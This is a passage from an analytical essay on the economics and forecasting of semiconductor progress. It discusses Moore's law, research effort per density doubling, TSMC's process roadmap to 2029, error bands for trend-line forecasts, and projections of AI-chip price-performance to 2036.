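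This early warning seems to have helped. In 2001 nobody knew how to make the 0.0041-square-micrometre DRAM cell that was the roadmap's target for 2013. Researchers had a solution by 2007, and the 2013 edition listed that year's cell as 0.0047 square micrometres, close to the target. In the 2017 edition, the nearest target without a known solution was only four years away.

But belief and roadmaps can't be the whole explanation. Moore's law was 27 years old when the first roadmap appeared, and Moore himself doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. In the late 1990s chipmakers beat the roadmap's dates, while the 73 GHz processors it projected never arrived. A shared target can help companies coordinate their work, but it can do little to overcome physical limits or weak demand. Flamm concedes that it may be impossible to tell how much the roadmaps contributed to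 the faster pace of the 1990s, because competition from Korea and Taiwan was growing at the same time.

Mollick questions whether there was ever a single law to fulfil. Moore switched from the chips that were cheapest per component to the most complex ones, and he left 1965 to 1968 out of his 1975 chart because no product in those years came close to the limit. By the early 1980s people were applying the law to DRAM, and later to microprocessors. If people keep restating a law to fit events, its accuracy is poor evidence for the power of belief. The criticism applies less to the trend itself, since the number of components grew enormously by all of these definitions.

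Mollick attributes the steady pace after the late 1970s to international competition. American companies tried advanced techniques on their 64-kilobit DRAMs and ran into delays, while Japanese companies upgraded their previous designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. If only American companies had been competing, the whole generation would have come late. Competition is a more convincing cause than belief, because a company that fell behind lost its customers whatever it believed.

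### Learning by making chips

When a factory starts a new process, many of its chips have defects. As engineers trace the causes, the yield (the share of chips that work) rises. The lithography specialist Chris Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that yields rose from around 20% in the 1970s to 80–90% by 2015. That alone gave manufacturers about four times as many good chips from the same silicon. Wafers also grew, and lithography machines became 100 times as expensive but also 100 times as fast. As a result, the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon stayed about the same for decades.

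Flamm shows what this meant for the price of a component:

cost per component = cost per unit of area × area of the chip / components per chip

If a new generation arrives every three years with four times as many components on twice the area, and the cost per unit of area stays constant, the cost per component halves each generation, a fall of 21% a year. The area of DRAM chips grew only about 1.4-fold per generation, because designers found ways to pack the cells more tightly. With that smaller growth, the cost per component falls to 1.4/4 = 0.35 of its old value each generation, or by 30% a year, which matches the fall in DRAM prices from 1974 to 1995.

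Yields can't repeat that contribution. Going from 85% to a perfect 100% would produce only 18% more good chips. Mack also reported in 2015 that the cost per unit of area had been rising by about 10% a year for a decade, mainly because of lithography. The area of a transistor was shrinking by about 25% a year, so transistors still became cheaper:

1.10 × 0.75 ≈ 0.83

From TSMC's N5 process to N2, however, logic circuits shrank by only about 11% a year. If the cost per unit of area kept rising at Mack's rate, the cost per transistor would hardly fall at all:

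1.10 × 0.89 ≈ 0.98

Production, research spending and time all increased together, so it is hard to say how much of the past progress came from experience. Wright's law, which forecasts costs from cumulative production, can therefore fit the data well even if experience was not the main cause. Experience with one generation also doesn't supply the inventions that the next one needs.

### Research effort per doubling

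*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of what those inventions cost. The paper divides the total research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The OECD points out that this isn't a headcount, because the spending also covers equipment and materials.

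Bloom and colleagues used the growth rate of transistors per chip as the measure of this research's output, and took it to be constant at one doubling every two years. Research effort rose by a factor of 18 from 1971 to 2014, so each unit of effort produced an eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971.

The factor depends on which spending counts. Only 8% of Intel's patents in 2010 were for semiconductors, compared with 75% in 1970. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the factor fell to 8. With a broader definition it rose to 26. Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but that mostly reflects how small the company was in 1971.

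Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, look for adjustments that would eliminate the increase. They halve the factor of 8, assuming that half of the remaining patents had nothing to do with transistor density. They then divide by 4 because talented people may have moved to software, and by 2 again because older companies may be slower. The required effort would then have fallen by half. These adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the effort per doubling stayed constant. The last two also matter little to a forecaster, who needs to know how many people a doubling takes, whatever the reason.

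Another objection is about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly calls it unsurprising that doubling the density of a chip takes more people when the chip is already millions of times as dense. Both are fair criticisms of the paper's title, but they don't change the practical finding that each doubling takes more research effort than the last.

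The magazine Asterisk cites research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that American companies obtain at least as many patents per dollar of R&D as in 1977. But this finding covers the whole economy, and a patent is a much smaller unit of progress than a Moore's law doubling. Asterisk calls Moore's law perhaps the most compelling counterevidence.

A more serious problem is that transistor counts leave out much of what chip companies now research. For example, Nvidia's first chip with matrix units gained far more speed in 16-bit arithmetic than its additional transistors can explain. The study's method would count the cost of developing such circuits as research effort, but it would not count most of the gain in speed as output. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how much research it takes to increase density than to how much it takes to increase computing performance. It also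 can't show why the effort rose. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that physical limits and rising costs both contribute, and that their effects are hard to separate.

### Factories and the companies that can afford them

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Kyu puts the cost at $14 billion in 2015. At that rate of doubling, a factory would have cost about $7 million in 1971 and would cost about $94 billion in 2026.

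The forward projection is much too high. In July 2026 TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this would probably pay for "four or more" plants (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), or at most $25 billion each on average. The comparison is rough because some of the plants will package chips, but factory costs have clearly grown far more slowly since 2015 than Rock's law predicts.

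Costs are still high enough to exclude almost every company. Bloom and colleagues name six chip companies as examples from their data: Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Of these, only Intel and Samsung still make the most advanced logic chips, and the only other company that does is TSMC. Kyu explains that rising costs led companies to specialise from the late 1980s. TSMC, for example, makes chips for many designers, so its factories stay busy even when some of the designers' products sell badly.

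Concentration saves money because fewer companies have to solve the same problem separately, but it also makes the pace more fragile. When Intel's 10 nm process was late, customers could buy similar chips from TSMC. If TSMC were late, they would have fewer alternatives, much like memory buyers before the Japanese companies entered the market.

A growing market has paid for the improvements in semiconductor technology. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of the US economy in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997, doubling its share about every ten years. No industry's share of the economy can keep growing forever, so this source of funding has a limit.

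### The AI boom pays for more factories

For now, AI is making the market grow much faster. TSMC planned to invest $40–42 billion in 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*, reports that TSMC first planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, then raised this in July to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than its 2025 plan. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

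TSMC kept the plan in October, when it had nearly 25 construction projects under way. 张雅琦's *台积电法说会* gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027. The money depends heavily on high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators. 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026) reports that this category supplied 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 68% a year later.

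Most of this spending will produce more chips rather than better ones. TSMC's next full process, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028, about three years after N2. It will offer almost 20% more density and either 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power. That is about the same small step as from N3E to N2, despite the record investment. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop such a process, build the factories and reach high volume, so TSMC committed to A14 well before the current surge in spending. If the boom makes transistors shrink faster at all, the effect should appear only in the 2030s.

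### If research effort stops growing, or grows faster

The study by Bloom and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what would happen if research effort stopped growing. The years from 1971 to 2014 contain 21.5 two-year doublings. Spreading the 18-fold rise evenly over them gives

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. With the factors of 8 and 26, the figure is 10% or 16%. The dispute over the total therefore makes little difference over the next few doublings.

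If the number of researchers stayed constant, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the one before. If the last doubling took two years, the next two would take about 2.3 and 2.6 years. Density would then grow by a factor of about 4 over five years instead of 5.7, and about 12 over ten years instead of 32. Density already grows more slowly than a doubling every two years, so these figures only indicate the size of the effect. They suggest a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop. A fall in investment could have a quicker effect, because a new process is of little use without factories to run it.

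Increasing research effort faster would speed up progress less than proportionally, because researchers duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 100 times as much research effort in a year would speed up progress only about 30-fold. By the same relationship, doubling the effort would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That gain would fade unless the effort kept growing, because the industry would reach the harder doublings sooner.

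AI could supply much of the additional effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that if AI systems become as capable as human researchers, companies could increase research by adding computing power, and that this might far outweigh the falling productivity of research. This forecast is about research in general and isn't a measurement from chip design. Chip design would probably benefit first, because engineers can test much of it in simulation. A new manufacturing process also needs physical experiments, new machines and months of test wafers, which more researchers, human or AI, can speed up only so much.

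## How far can a trend line be trusted over five or ten years?

If the cost of a transistor kept falling at its long-run rate, it would drop nearly 150-fold in ten years. Past experience with such forecasts suggests a typical error of a factor of three or four in either direction. At that rate of decline, an error of this size means reaching the predicted cost less than three years early or late.

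This estimate of the error comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which derives a formula for a trend line's expected error and tests it on the cost histories of 53 technologies.

### Shocks that do not wear off

The model works with the logarithm of cost. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

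The shocks average zero, and the volatility is their typical size. A volatility of 0.2 means that after one year, the cost is usually within about 20% of what the drift alone would have produced.

Most people who extend a trend instead fit a straight line through all the past points and continue it, which treats every deviation as temporary. Suppose a component costs $100 and its cost has long fallen by 20% a year, but then stays at $100 for a year. A line fitted to the long record would hardly change, so it would predict about $64 for the following year, as if the industry were going to catch up. The model treats the delay as permanent, so it takes 20% off the current $100 and forecasts $80. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts starting from the latest actual cost were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

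The forecaster still has to estimate the drift, which is the total change in log cost divided by the number of years, so the estimate depends only on the first and last years of the record.

### How fast the error grows

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the yearly volatility squared, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the typical error from this source grows with the square root of time.

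The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift. An estimate from m changes has an expected squared error of 1/m. A wrong drift pushes the forecast off by the same amount every year, so the resulting error grows in proportion to τ, and its square in proportion to τ². The term matters little when the forecast is much shorter than the record, but it equals the term for future shocks when the two are the same length.

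The fraction in front is there because the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility from the same m changes. The fraction is close to 1 unless the record is short.

With 15 past changes and an illustrative volatility of 0.2, the formula gives

five years: 14/12 × (5 + 25/15) ≈ 7.8, and √7.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.56

ten years: 14/12 × (10 + 100/15) ≈ 19.4, and √19.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.88

These are errors in the logarithm, so they correspond to factors of e^0.56 ≈ 1.75 at five years and e^0.88 ≈ 2.4 at ten. If the trend line gives a tenfold improvement in five years, the one-sigma band runs from 5.7-fold to 17.5-fold, and the outcome should fall inside it about 70% of the time.

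A short record makes the forecast much worse. With five past changes instead of 15, the ten-year factor rises from 2.4 to 4.7. The formula can't be used with three or fewer changes. Epoch AI's price-performance series for AI chips covers 2023 to 2025, so it contains only two full yearly changes.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The remaining 53 included transistors and DRAM as well as acrylic fibre, beer and milk. For every year in each record, they used only the data up to that year to forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift from the latest five changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the technology's own volatility so that they could pool the errors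 for technologies as different as milk and transistors.

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks come in runs, so one disappointing year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. The corrected formula matches the errors well at nearly every horizon.

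The 63% figure is less reliable than its good match with the forecast errors suggests, because it was chosen to fit them. Direct estimates from the individual cost records average only about 25%, with 19% for transistors and 14% for DRAM. The correction may partly compensate for something else the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. The wider band is still the safer choice for a forecaster, since it describes the errors that actually occurred.

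The selection of technologies also makes trend lines look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which they left out because its cost had risen. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to do the same.

### The error for computing hardware

The paper gives volatilities for three kinds of computing hardware, all above 0.2. The table shows the resulting one-sigma error factors, again with 15 past changes.

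| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Volatility | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years, correlated shocks | 10 years, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | – | 0.20 | 1.75 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Transistor | 39% | 0.24 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Hard disk | 44% | 0.32 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 9.4 |

The transistor record is actually 38 years long. Using all 37 changes reduces the last figure in its row from 4.1 to 3.3.

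Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, volatility is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log cost. By that rule the transistor should have a volatility of 0.40, but its actual volatility was lower, so its progress was unusually steady for its speed.

Converted into years of progress, the ten-year error with correlated shocks is 2.8 years for transistors, 3.3 for hard disks and 5 for DRAM. The error factor for solar panels is only 2.4, but because their cost falls by about 10% a year, that equals nearly nine years of progress. Fast trends are therefore easier to use for predicting when a technology will reach a given level than for predicting how far it will have advanced by a given date.

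In April 2026, during a memory shortage, Gartner expected DRAM prices to rise by 125% that year. Such a rise would be a shock 3.3 times the usual size when measured against the old trend of a 36% yearly fall, and more than twice the usual size when measured against flat prices. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme shocks are more common than a bell curve implies, but their data mix costs with prices, and a shortage moves prices far more than costs.

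### Does cumulative production forecast better than time?

Wright's law gives a different kind of trend line, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. For transistors, that percentage is about 44%.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 of the same technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by assuming the forecaster already knew the industry's future production. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than the plain time trend's, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

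The reason is that cumulative production itself follows a smooth trend, because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. For transistors it grew by 0.58 a year on the log scale, or 79%. Wright's law says that log cost falls by 0.85 times as much:

0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 0.49

The measured drift is 0.50, so the two methods give almost the same forecast. Wright's law leaves slightly smaller shocks unexplained for transistors, about the same for DRAM and larger ones for hard disks.

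The two forecasts would diverge if production growth changed. If the yearly log growth of cumulative transistor production halved to 0.29, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 22% a year instead of 39%. By the same logic, a boom in AI chips should make them cheaper faster. These predictions hold only if production causes costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues point out that falling costs can also raise production, since cheaper products sell better. They also cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Wright's law is therefore probably more useful for warning that the rate of decline can change than for calculating the new rate.

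### A lasting change of slope

Both methods assume that the future will resemble the period used to estimate the trend. They allow for bad years, but not for a permanent change in the rate of progress.

Clock rates rose 19-fold from 1995 to 2005. Another ten years at that rate would have brought them from 3.8 GHz to 72 GHz, but Intel's fastest desktop chip reached only 4.2 GHz, so the forecast would have been 17 times too high. That error is much larger than the model's one-sigma factor of about 4, calculated with ten past changes, a volatility of 0.2 and correlated shocks.

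Transistor cost, which levelled off after about 2012, is an even clearer case. If it stayed flat for ten years, a forecast based on the long-run rate would be wrong by a factor of nearly 150. According to the model, the chance of a shortfall that large is about one in a thousand. A forecaster who knew something about chips should have put it much higher, because Dennard scaling had already failed and lithography was getting more expensive.

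A trend line also adjusts slowly when the growth rate changes. In 2010, someone using the previous 15 years of clock rates would still have predicted about 10 GHz for 2015, because the average included ten years of fast growth. Using only the previous five years would have given 4.0 GHz, which is nearly right.

Farmer and Lafond compared records of up to 16 yearly changes and found that longer records gave smaller forecast errors. Their data include real breaks in trend, but they conclude that these are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. That is good evidence about technologies in general, but it is less reassuring about a technology whose makers acknowledge that they are running out of their main source of gains.

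A break in the trend can also be an improvement, as when matrix units sped up Nvidia's chips after 2016. Growth in price-performance may have slowed and then sped up again. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, described price-performance as doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s, and every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI's recent estimate of a 1.7-year doubling time suggests that the faster pace has returned, at least for AI chips.

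### Which way do the errors lean?

An unbiased trend line should be too pessimistic about as often as it is too optimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's test, costs many years ahead tended to be slightly higher than forecast, so progress was a little slower than the trend. For forecasts of up to 11 years, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For longer forecasts, there is some evidence that the bias is real, but it comes from fewer technologies.

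Trend lines therefore don't seem to underestimate progress systematically. An observer who repeatedly underestimates it must be departing from the trend, for example by expecting a slowdown that doesn't come or by starting from an outdated figure.

### Density and interconnect: Veedrac's forecast of 2021

In 2021 a writer known as Veedrac argued that chips were not about to stop improving. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Veedrac thought transistor density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers learned to stack circuits in three dimensions.

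Nvidia's GPUs had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre when Veedrac made the forecast, and the IRDS roadmap implied a 20-fold increase, to about a billion, by around 2028. Veedrac expected progress to roughly match the roadmap until then. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, or roughly 210 million per square millimetre. That is a fourfold gain, and density would have to rise almost fivefold from there in two years to reach the forecast.

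Veedrac graded the essay four years later and reached a similar conclusion about density, saying that SRAM had nearly stopped shrinking and that the essay had underrated this serious problem. The essay had also listed many technologies that might replace DRAM. None of them did, and ordinary DRAM improved somewhat more than Veedrac had expected. Having ten candidates helped less than it seemed to, because new kinds of memory fail so often.

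The same self-assessment found that accelerators and the links between chips had met or beaten expectations. Current figures support this. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Rubin performs 4,000 trillion, a 13-fold gain in six years.

Memory and the links between chips have improved enough to affect how much work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses an index, introduced by Epoch AI in November 2026, that also counts memory and communication between chips. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but the ratio between them, about 1.8, is a gain that a forecast of operations per second alone would have missed.

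### Energy efficiency: Cannell's odds

In the debate over Veedrac's essay, Jacob Cannell argued that energy was the tighter limit on GPUs. Cannell gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. If these odds describe a bell curve on a log scale, the median gain is 17-fold and one standard deviation is a factor of 4. That is a wide range for a six- or seven-year forecast, about as wide as the five-year band for DRAM.

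Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. From late 2021, that rate would give

by the start of 2028: 1.4⁶ ≈ 7.5

by the end of 2028: 1.4⁷ ≈ 10.5

So a tenfold gain would be close to the trend, and Cannell's middle estimate was above it.

Efficiency at 16 bits has recently improved more slowly than the trend. Rahman gives 1.4 trillion operations per joule for the H100 of 2022 and up to 2.1 trillion for Meta's MTIA accelerator, which was available by 2024. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 performs about 2.0 trillion. That is 1.5 times the H100's figure after three years, whereas the trend predicts 2.7 times. The B300 is only 1.6 to 2.6 times as efficient as the A100, whose versions drew between 250 and 400 watts.

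But Cannell later said that his tenfold forecast combined a factor of about 2 from better transistors with a factor of about 5 from matrix units for low-precision numbers. The B300 performs 12.7 trillion operations per joule at 4 bits, so a user who went from 16-bit numbers on an A100 to 4-bit numbers on a B300 has already gained between 10- and 16-fold. If lower precision counts, the tenfold forecast has come true early. At a fixed 16 bits it will probably fail, and a hundredfold gain looks unattainable in either case.

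### A ceiling for GPUs: Epoch's projection of 2022

*Predicting GPU Performance* makes a forecast using a model that Epoch AI fitted to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. The size of the process node and the number of cores explained nearly all the progress over that period. In the forecast, nodes shrink at their historical rate until they reach a physical limit of at least 0.7 nm. Designers then keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each, until that stops working too.

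The model predicted that the best GPUs would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, excluding tensor cores. That period has not arrived, so only the growth rate can be checked. The model projected that the speed of top GPUs would double every 2.69 years, or grow 3.6-fold in five years. Rahman found a slightly faster doubling time of 2.3 years at 16 bits, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Epoch AI's newer estimate without tensor cores is slower, at 20% a year, which means doubling about every 3.8 years. The projected rate was therefore reasonable for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores.

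The ceiling is much less convincing, because the model treats node names as lengths. Epoch AI defended this by showing that the names had closely tracked a transistor's smallest dimension. But imec's roadmap already extends to a "0.3 nm" node, less than half the supposed physical minimum.

The model also produced a higher ceiling for the median GPU than for the best GPUs, which is impossible if both face the same physical limits. Epoch AI acknowledged this and put more trust in the forecast for the best GPUs, but the discrepancy shows how strongly the ceiling depends on the slope of the fitted line.

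Another weak point was Epoch AI's argument that a tenfold increase in silicon area would raise performance only about threefold. It relied on a rule that performance grows with the square root of area, which suits a single processor core better than a chip that does thousands of operations in parallel. Blackwell's second die roughly doubled the chip's speed at matrix arithmetic.

Epoch AI's projection excluded the units that AI developers use, so it did not set a limit on AI chips. In 2025, the B300 exceeded the projected maximum, reaching 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The forecast may still come true for 32-bit arithmetic, but it would be of little use to AI developers.

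### Forecasts of what a dollar buys

In 2020 Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast the price of computing as part of an estimate of when AI might transform the economy. Two years later, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered a similar question. Hadshar compares the two in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2024. Cotra's revised forecast from 2022 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. An Epoch AI estimate for 2023 was already higher than both. Part of the gap arises because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra estimated that large buyers paid a third to a half as much.

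Wrong starting points did much of the damage. Hadshar reports that some tournament forecasters relied on old data and unknowingly predicted future prices higher than those already available. Cotra's starting point had been too low as well. Her 2022 revision allowed for a chip two to three times as powerful, for the discounts to large buyers, and for programs that used half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Taking the middle of each range,

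2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9

At Cotra's rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, a ninefold correction equals about eight years of progress. No plausible error in the growth rate could have mattered as much over a five-year forecast.

Cotra's growth rate has been more accurate. It implies a fourfold gain in five years, compared with 7.3-fold at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The two differ by a factor of 1.8, which is within the five-year band for a volatility of 0.2, so even if the recent pace continues, a miss of that size would not be surprising for a trend line. The superforecasters' prices imply a doubling only every 4.1 years, or 2.3-fold in five. That looks far too slow so far, although it is an average for 2024 to 2050 and most of that period is still to come.

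A simple trend line would also have been hard to beat in the rest of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did worse than a rule that extended the current trend, and the median of all their forecasts did not beat it. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such a rule. The participants underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and knowledge but overestimated progress in clean technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

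Forecasters have also expected too much of GPUs. In *What will be the average top price performance*, 45 users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted how many points on a graphics benchmark a dollar would buy. For one date, the result was below 40, although their combined forecast had a median of 68 and gave only a 2% chance of a result that low.

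## What hardware should we expect by 2036?

If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, computing that costs $30,000 today will cost about $1,900 in 2036, after inflation. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the pace that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023, the same computing will cost about $560. The chips and processes that manufacturers have announced fit the slower rate better, but the announcements stop at 2029.

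### Three projections

Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, and GPUs improved at almost exactly that rate from 2006 to 2021. A middle rate of 37% a year is near the bottom of the confidence interval for the recent pace and slightly below the 41% that the MIT study found for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time, years | Gain in ten years | Likely range |
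|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.5 | 16-fold | 5 to 53 |
| 37% | 2.2 | 23-fold | 7 to 77 |
| 49% | 1.7 | 54-fold | 16 to 178 |

The ranges use the ten-year error factor of 3.3 for a trend with a volatility of 0.2 and correlated shocks. The outcome should fall inside the range about 70% of the time, provided the underlying trend doesn't change. The ranges overlap so much that a 30-fold gain would be unsurprising under any of the three rates.

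The range for the fastest rate, 49% a year, is too narrow because it is calculated as if there were 15 past yearly changes, and the record for that rate has only two. The rate's confidence interval alone, 36% to 66% a year, compounds to between 22-fold and 159-fold over ten years.

### TSMC's processes up to 2029

TSMC has announced four processes beyond its 2 nm generation. N2P is an improved version of N2, and N3P is the 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

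| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 1.07–1.10 times | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | about 1.2 times | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2P | – | up to +14% | up to −23% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06 times | – | – |
| A12 | 2029 | N3P | – | – | up to 2.3 times the energy efficiency |

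A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, and A12 is a version of A14 with the same change. TSMC (2024) planned to start producing A16 in 2026. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, now says the process will be ready in 2026 but volume production should begin in 2027, depending on customers. Citing industry sources, 李 gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for volume production in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. These dates may describe the same schedule, since IT之家 reports that production will ramp up around the end of the year and the first chips will appear about a year later.

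The claims for A14 have changed very little since TSMC (2025) announced that it would offer up to 15% more speed or 30% less power than N2. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) gives lower figures, mostly because it compares A14 with N2P, which is already better than N2. TSMC's December conference paper reports that A14's transistors and yields are on track for 2028, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026).

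SRAM barely shrank for two generations, but its density should rise 1.28-fold from N2P to A14, to 48 million bits per square millimetre, a larger gain than for logic. IT之家 puts the area of an A14 cell below 0.017 square micrometres, still only about a fifth less than the 0.021 of a 5 nm cell eight years earlier. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026) reports that A14's SRAM delivers 38% more bandwidth per unit of area than N2P's, with 24% better energy efficiency. Both help reduce the time and energy spent moving data.

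None of these processes needs the new high-aperture EUV machines, which Zhang called "very, very expensive". Intel plans to use them from 2027 or 2028. If TSMC needs them in the 2030s, they could print finer lines, but at a higher cost per wafer.

### How much of a tenfold gain would the nodes supply?

TSMC's 2.3-fold figure for A12 can be checked against its other claims. From 3 nm to N2 a circuit uses 25–30% less power, from N2 to A14 it uses 25–30% less again, and moving the power wiring saves another 15–20%. Taking the middle of each range,

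(1 / 0.725)² × (1 / 0.825) ≈ 2.3

For the years after 2029, suppose TSMC manages two more full steps by 2035, each as large as the step from N2 to A14. Then operations per joule would improve by

2.3 × (1 / 0.725)² ≈ 4.4

Density would take four steps of 1.2 from 3 nm, plus about 8% from moving the power wiring:

1.2⁴ × 1.08 ≈ 2.2

A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings. On these assumptions, new nodes would supply about 2.1 of them for energy efficiency but only 1.2 for density. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC intends to introduce a new data-centre process every two years. If each brought a full step, there would be time for one more before 2036, and the total gains would rise to about 6 times for energy efficiency and 2.7 times for density. But these figures are also best cases, because a designer who uses some of the gain for speed doesn't get the full power saving.

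Density is the better guide to price, because a buyer pays for silicon area. If wafer prices only keep up with inflation, density contributes a factor of 2.2 to performance per dollar, and everything else has to supply the rest:

- for a 16-fold gain, a factor of about 7
- for a 23-fold gain, about 10
- for a 54-fold gain, about 24

From the P100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold when operations are weighted by their number of bits. Density rose 5.2-fold, so everything else contributed a factor of about 7, after allowing for higher prices. Even the slowest projection therefore assumes that engineers can repeat in ten years what they achieved in the last nine, without the one-time gain from inventing matrix units.

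Some of the gain could come from lower profit margins. Google's TPU v6e, valued at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, offers 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at its market price. If competition closed that gap completely, buyers would get 2.6 times as much performance per dollar without any improvement in the chips. Combined with a repeat of the past 7-fold gain, that would be an 18-fold gain, enough for the 37% rate but not the 49% rate.

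### Bigger packages, stacked chips and new memory

Nvidia's next architecture after Rubin is Feynman. 快科技's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026) cites industry sources that expect Feynman in the second half of 2028, built on A16. They also expect it to have stacked logic dies, customised HBM and optical links inside the package. If so, buyers of AI hardware will first benefit from A16 more than two years after Rubin shipped.

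The largest announced gains per chip come from packaging. Engineers measure a package's size in reticles, where one reticle is the area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC (2026) produces 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028. That version would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM, compared with two compute dies and eight stacks in Rubin. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS reports up to 24 stacks in 2029.

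A package with ten dies instead of two would be about five times as fast even if the dies never improved, but the buyer would also pay for five times as much silicon and power. A forecaster who compares the speed of one "chip" in 2026 with one in 2030 will therefore see a very large speedup, much of which comes from the product being larger.

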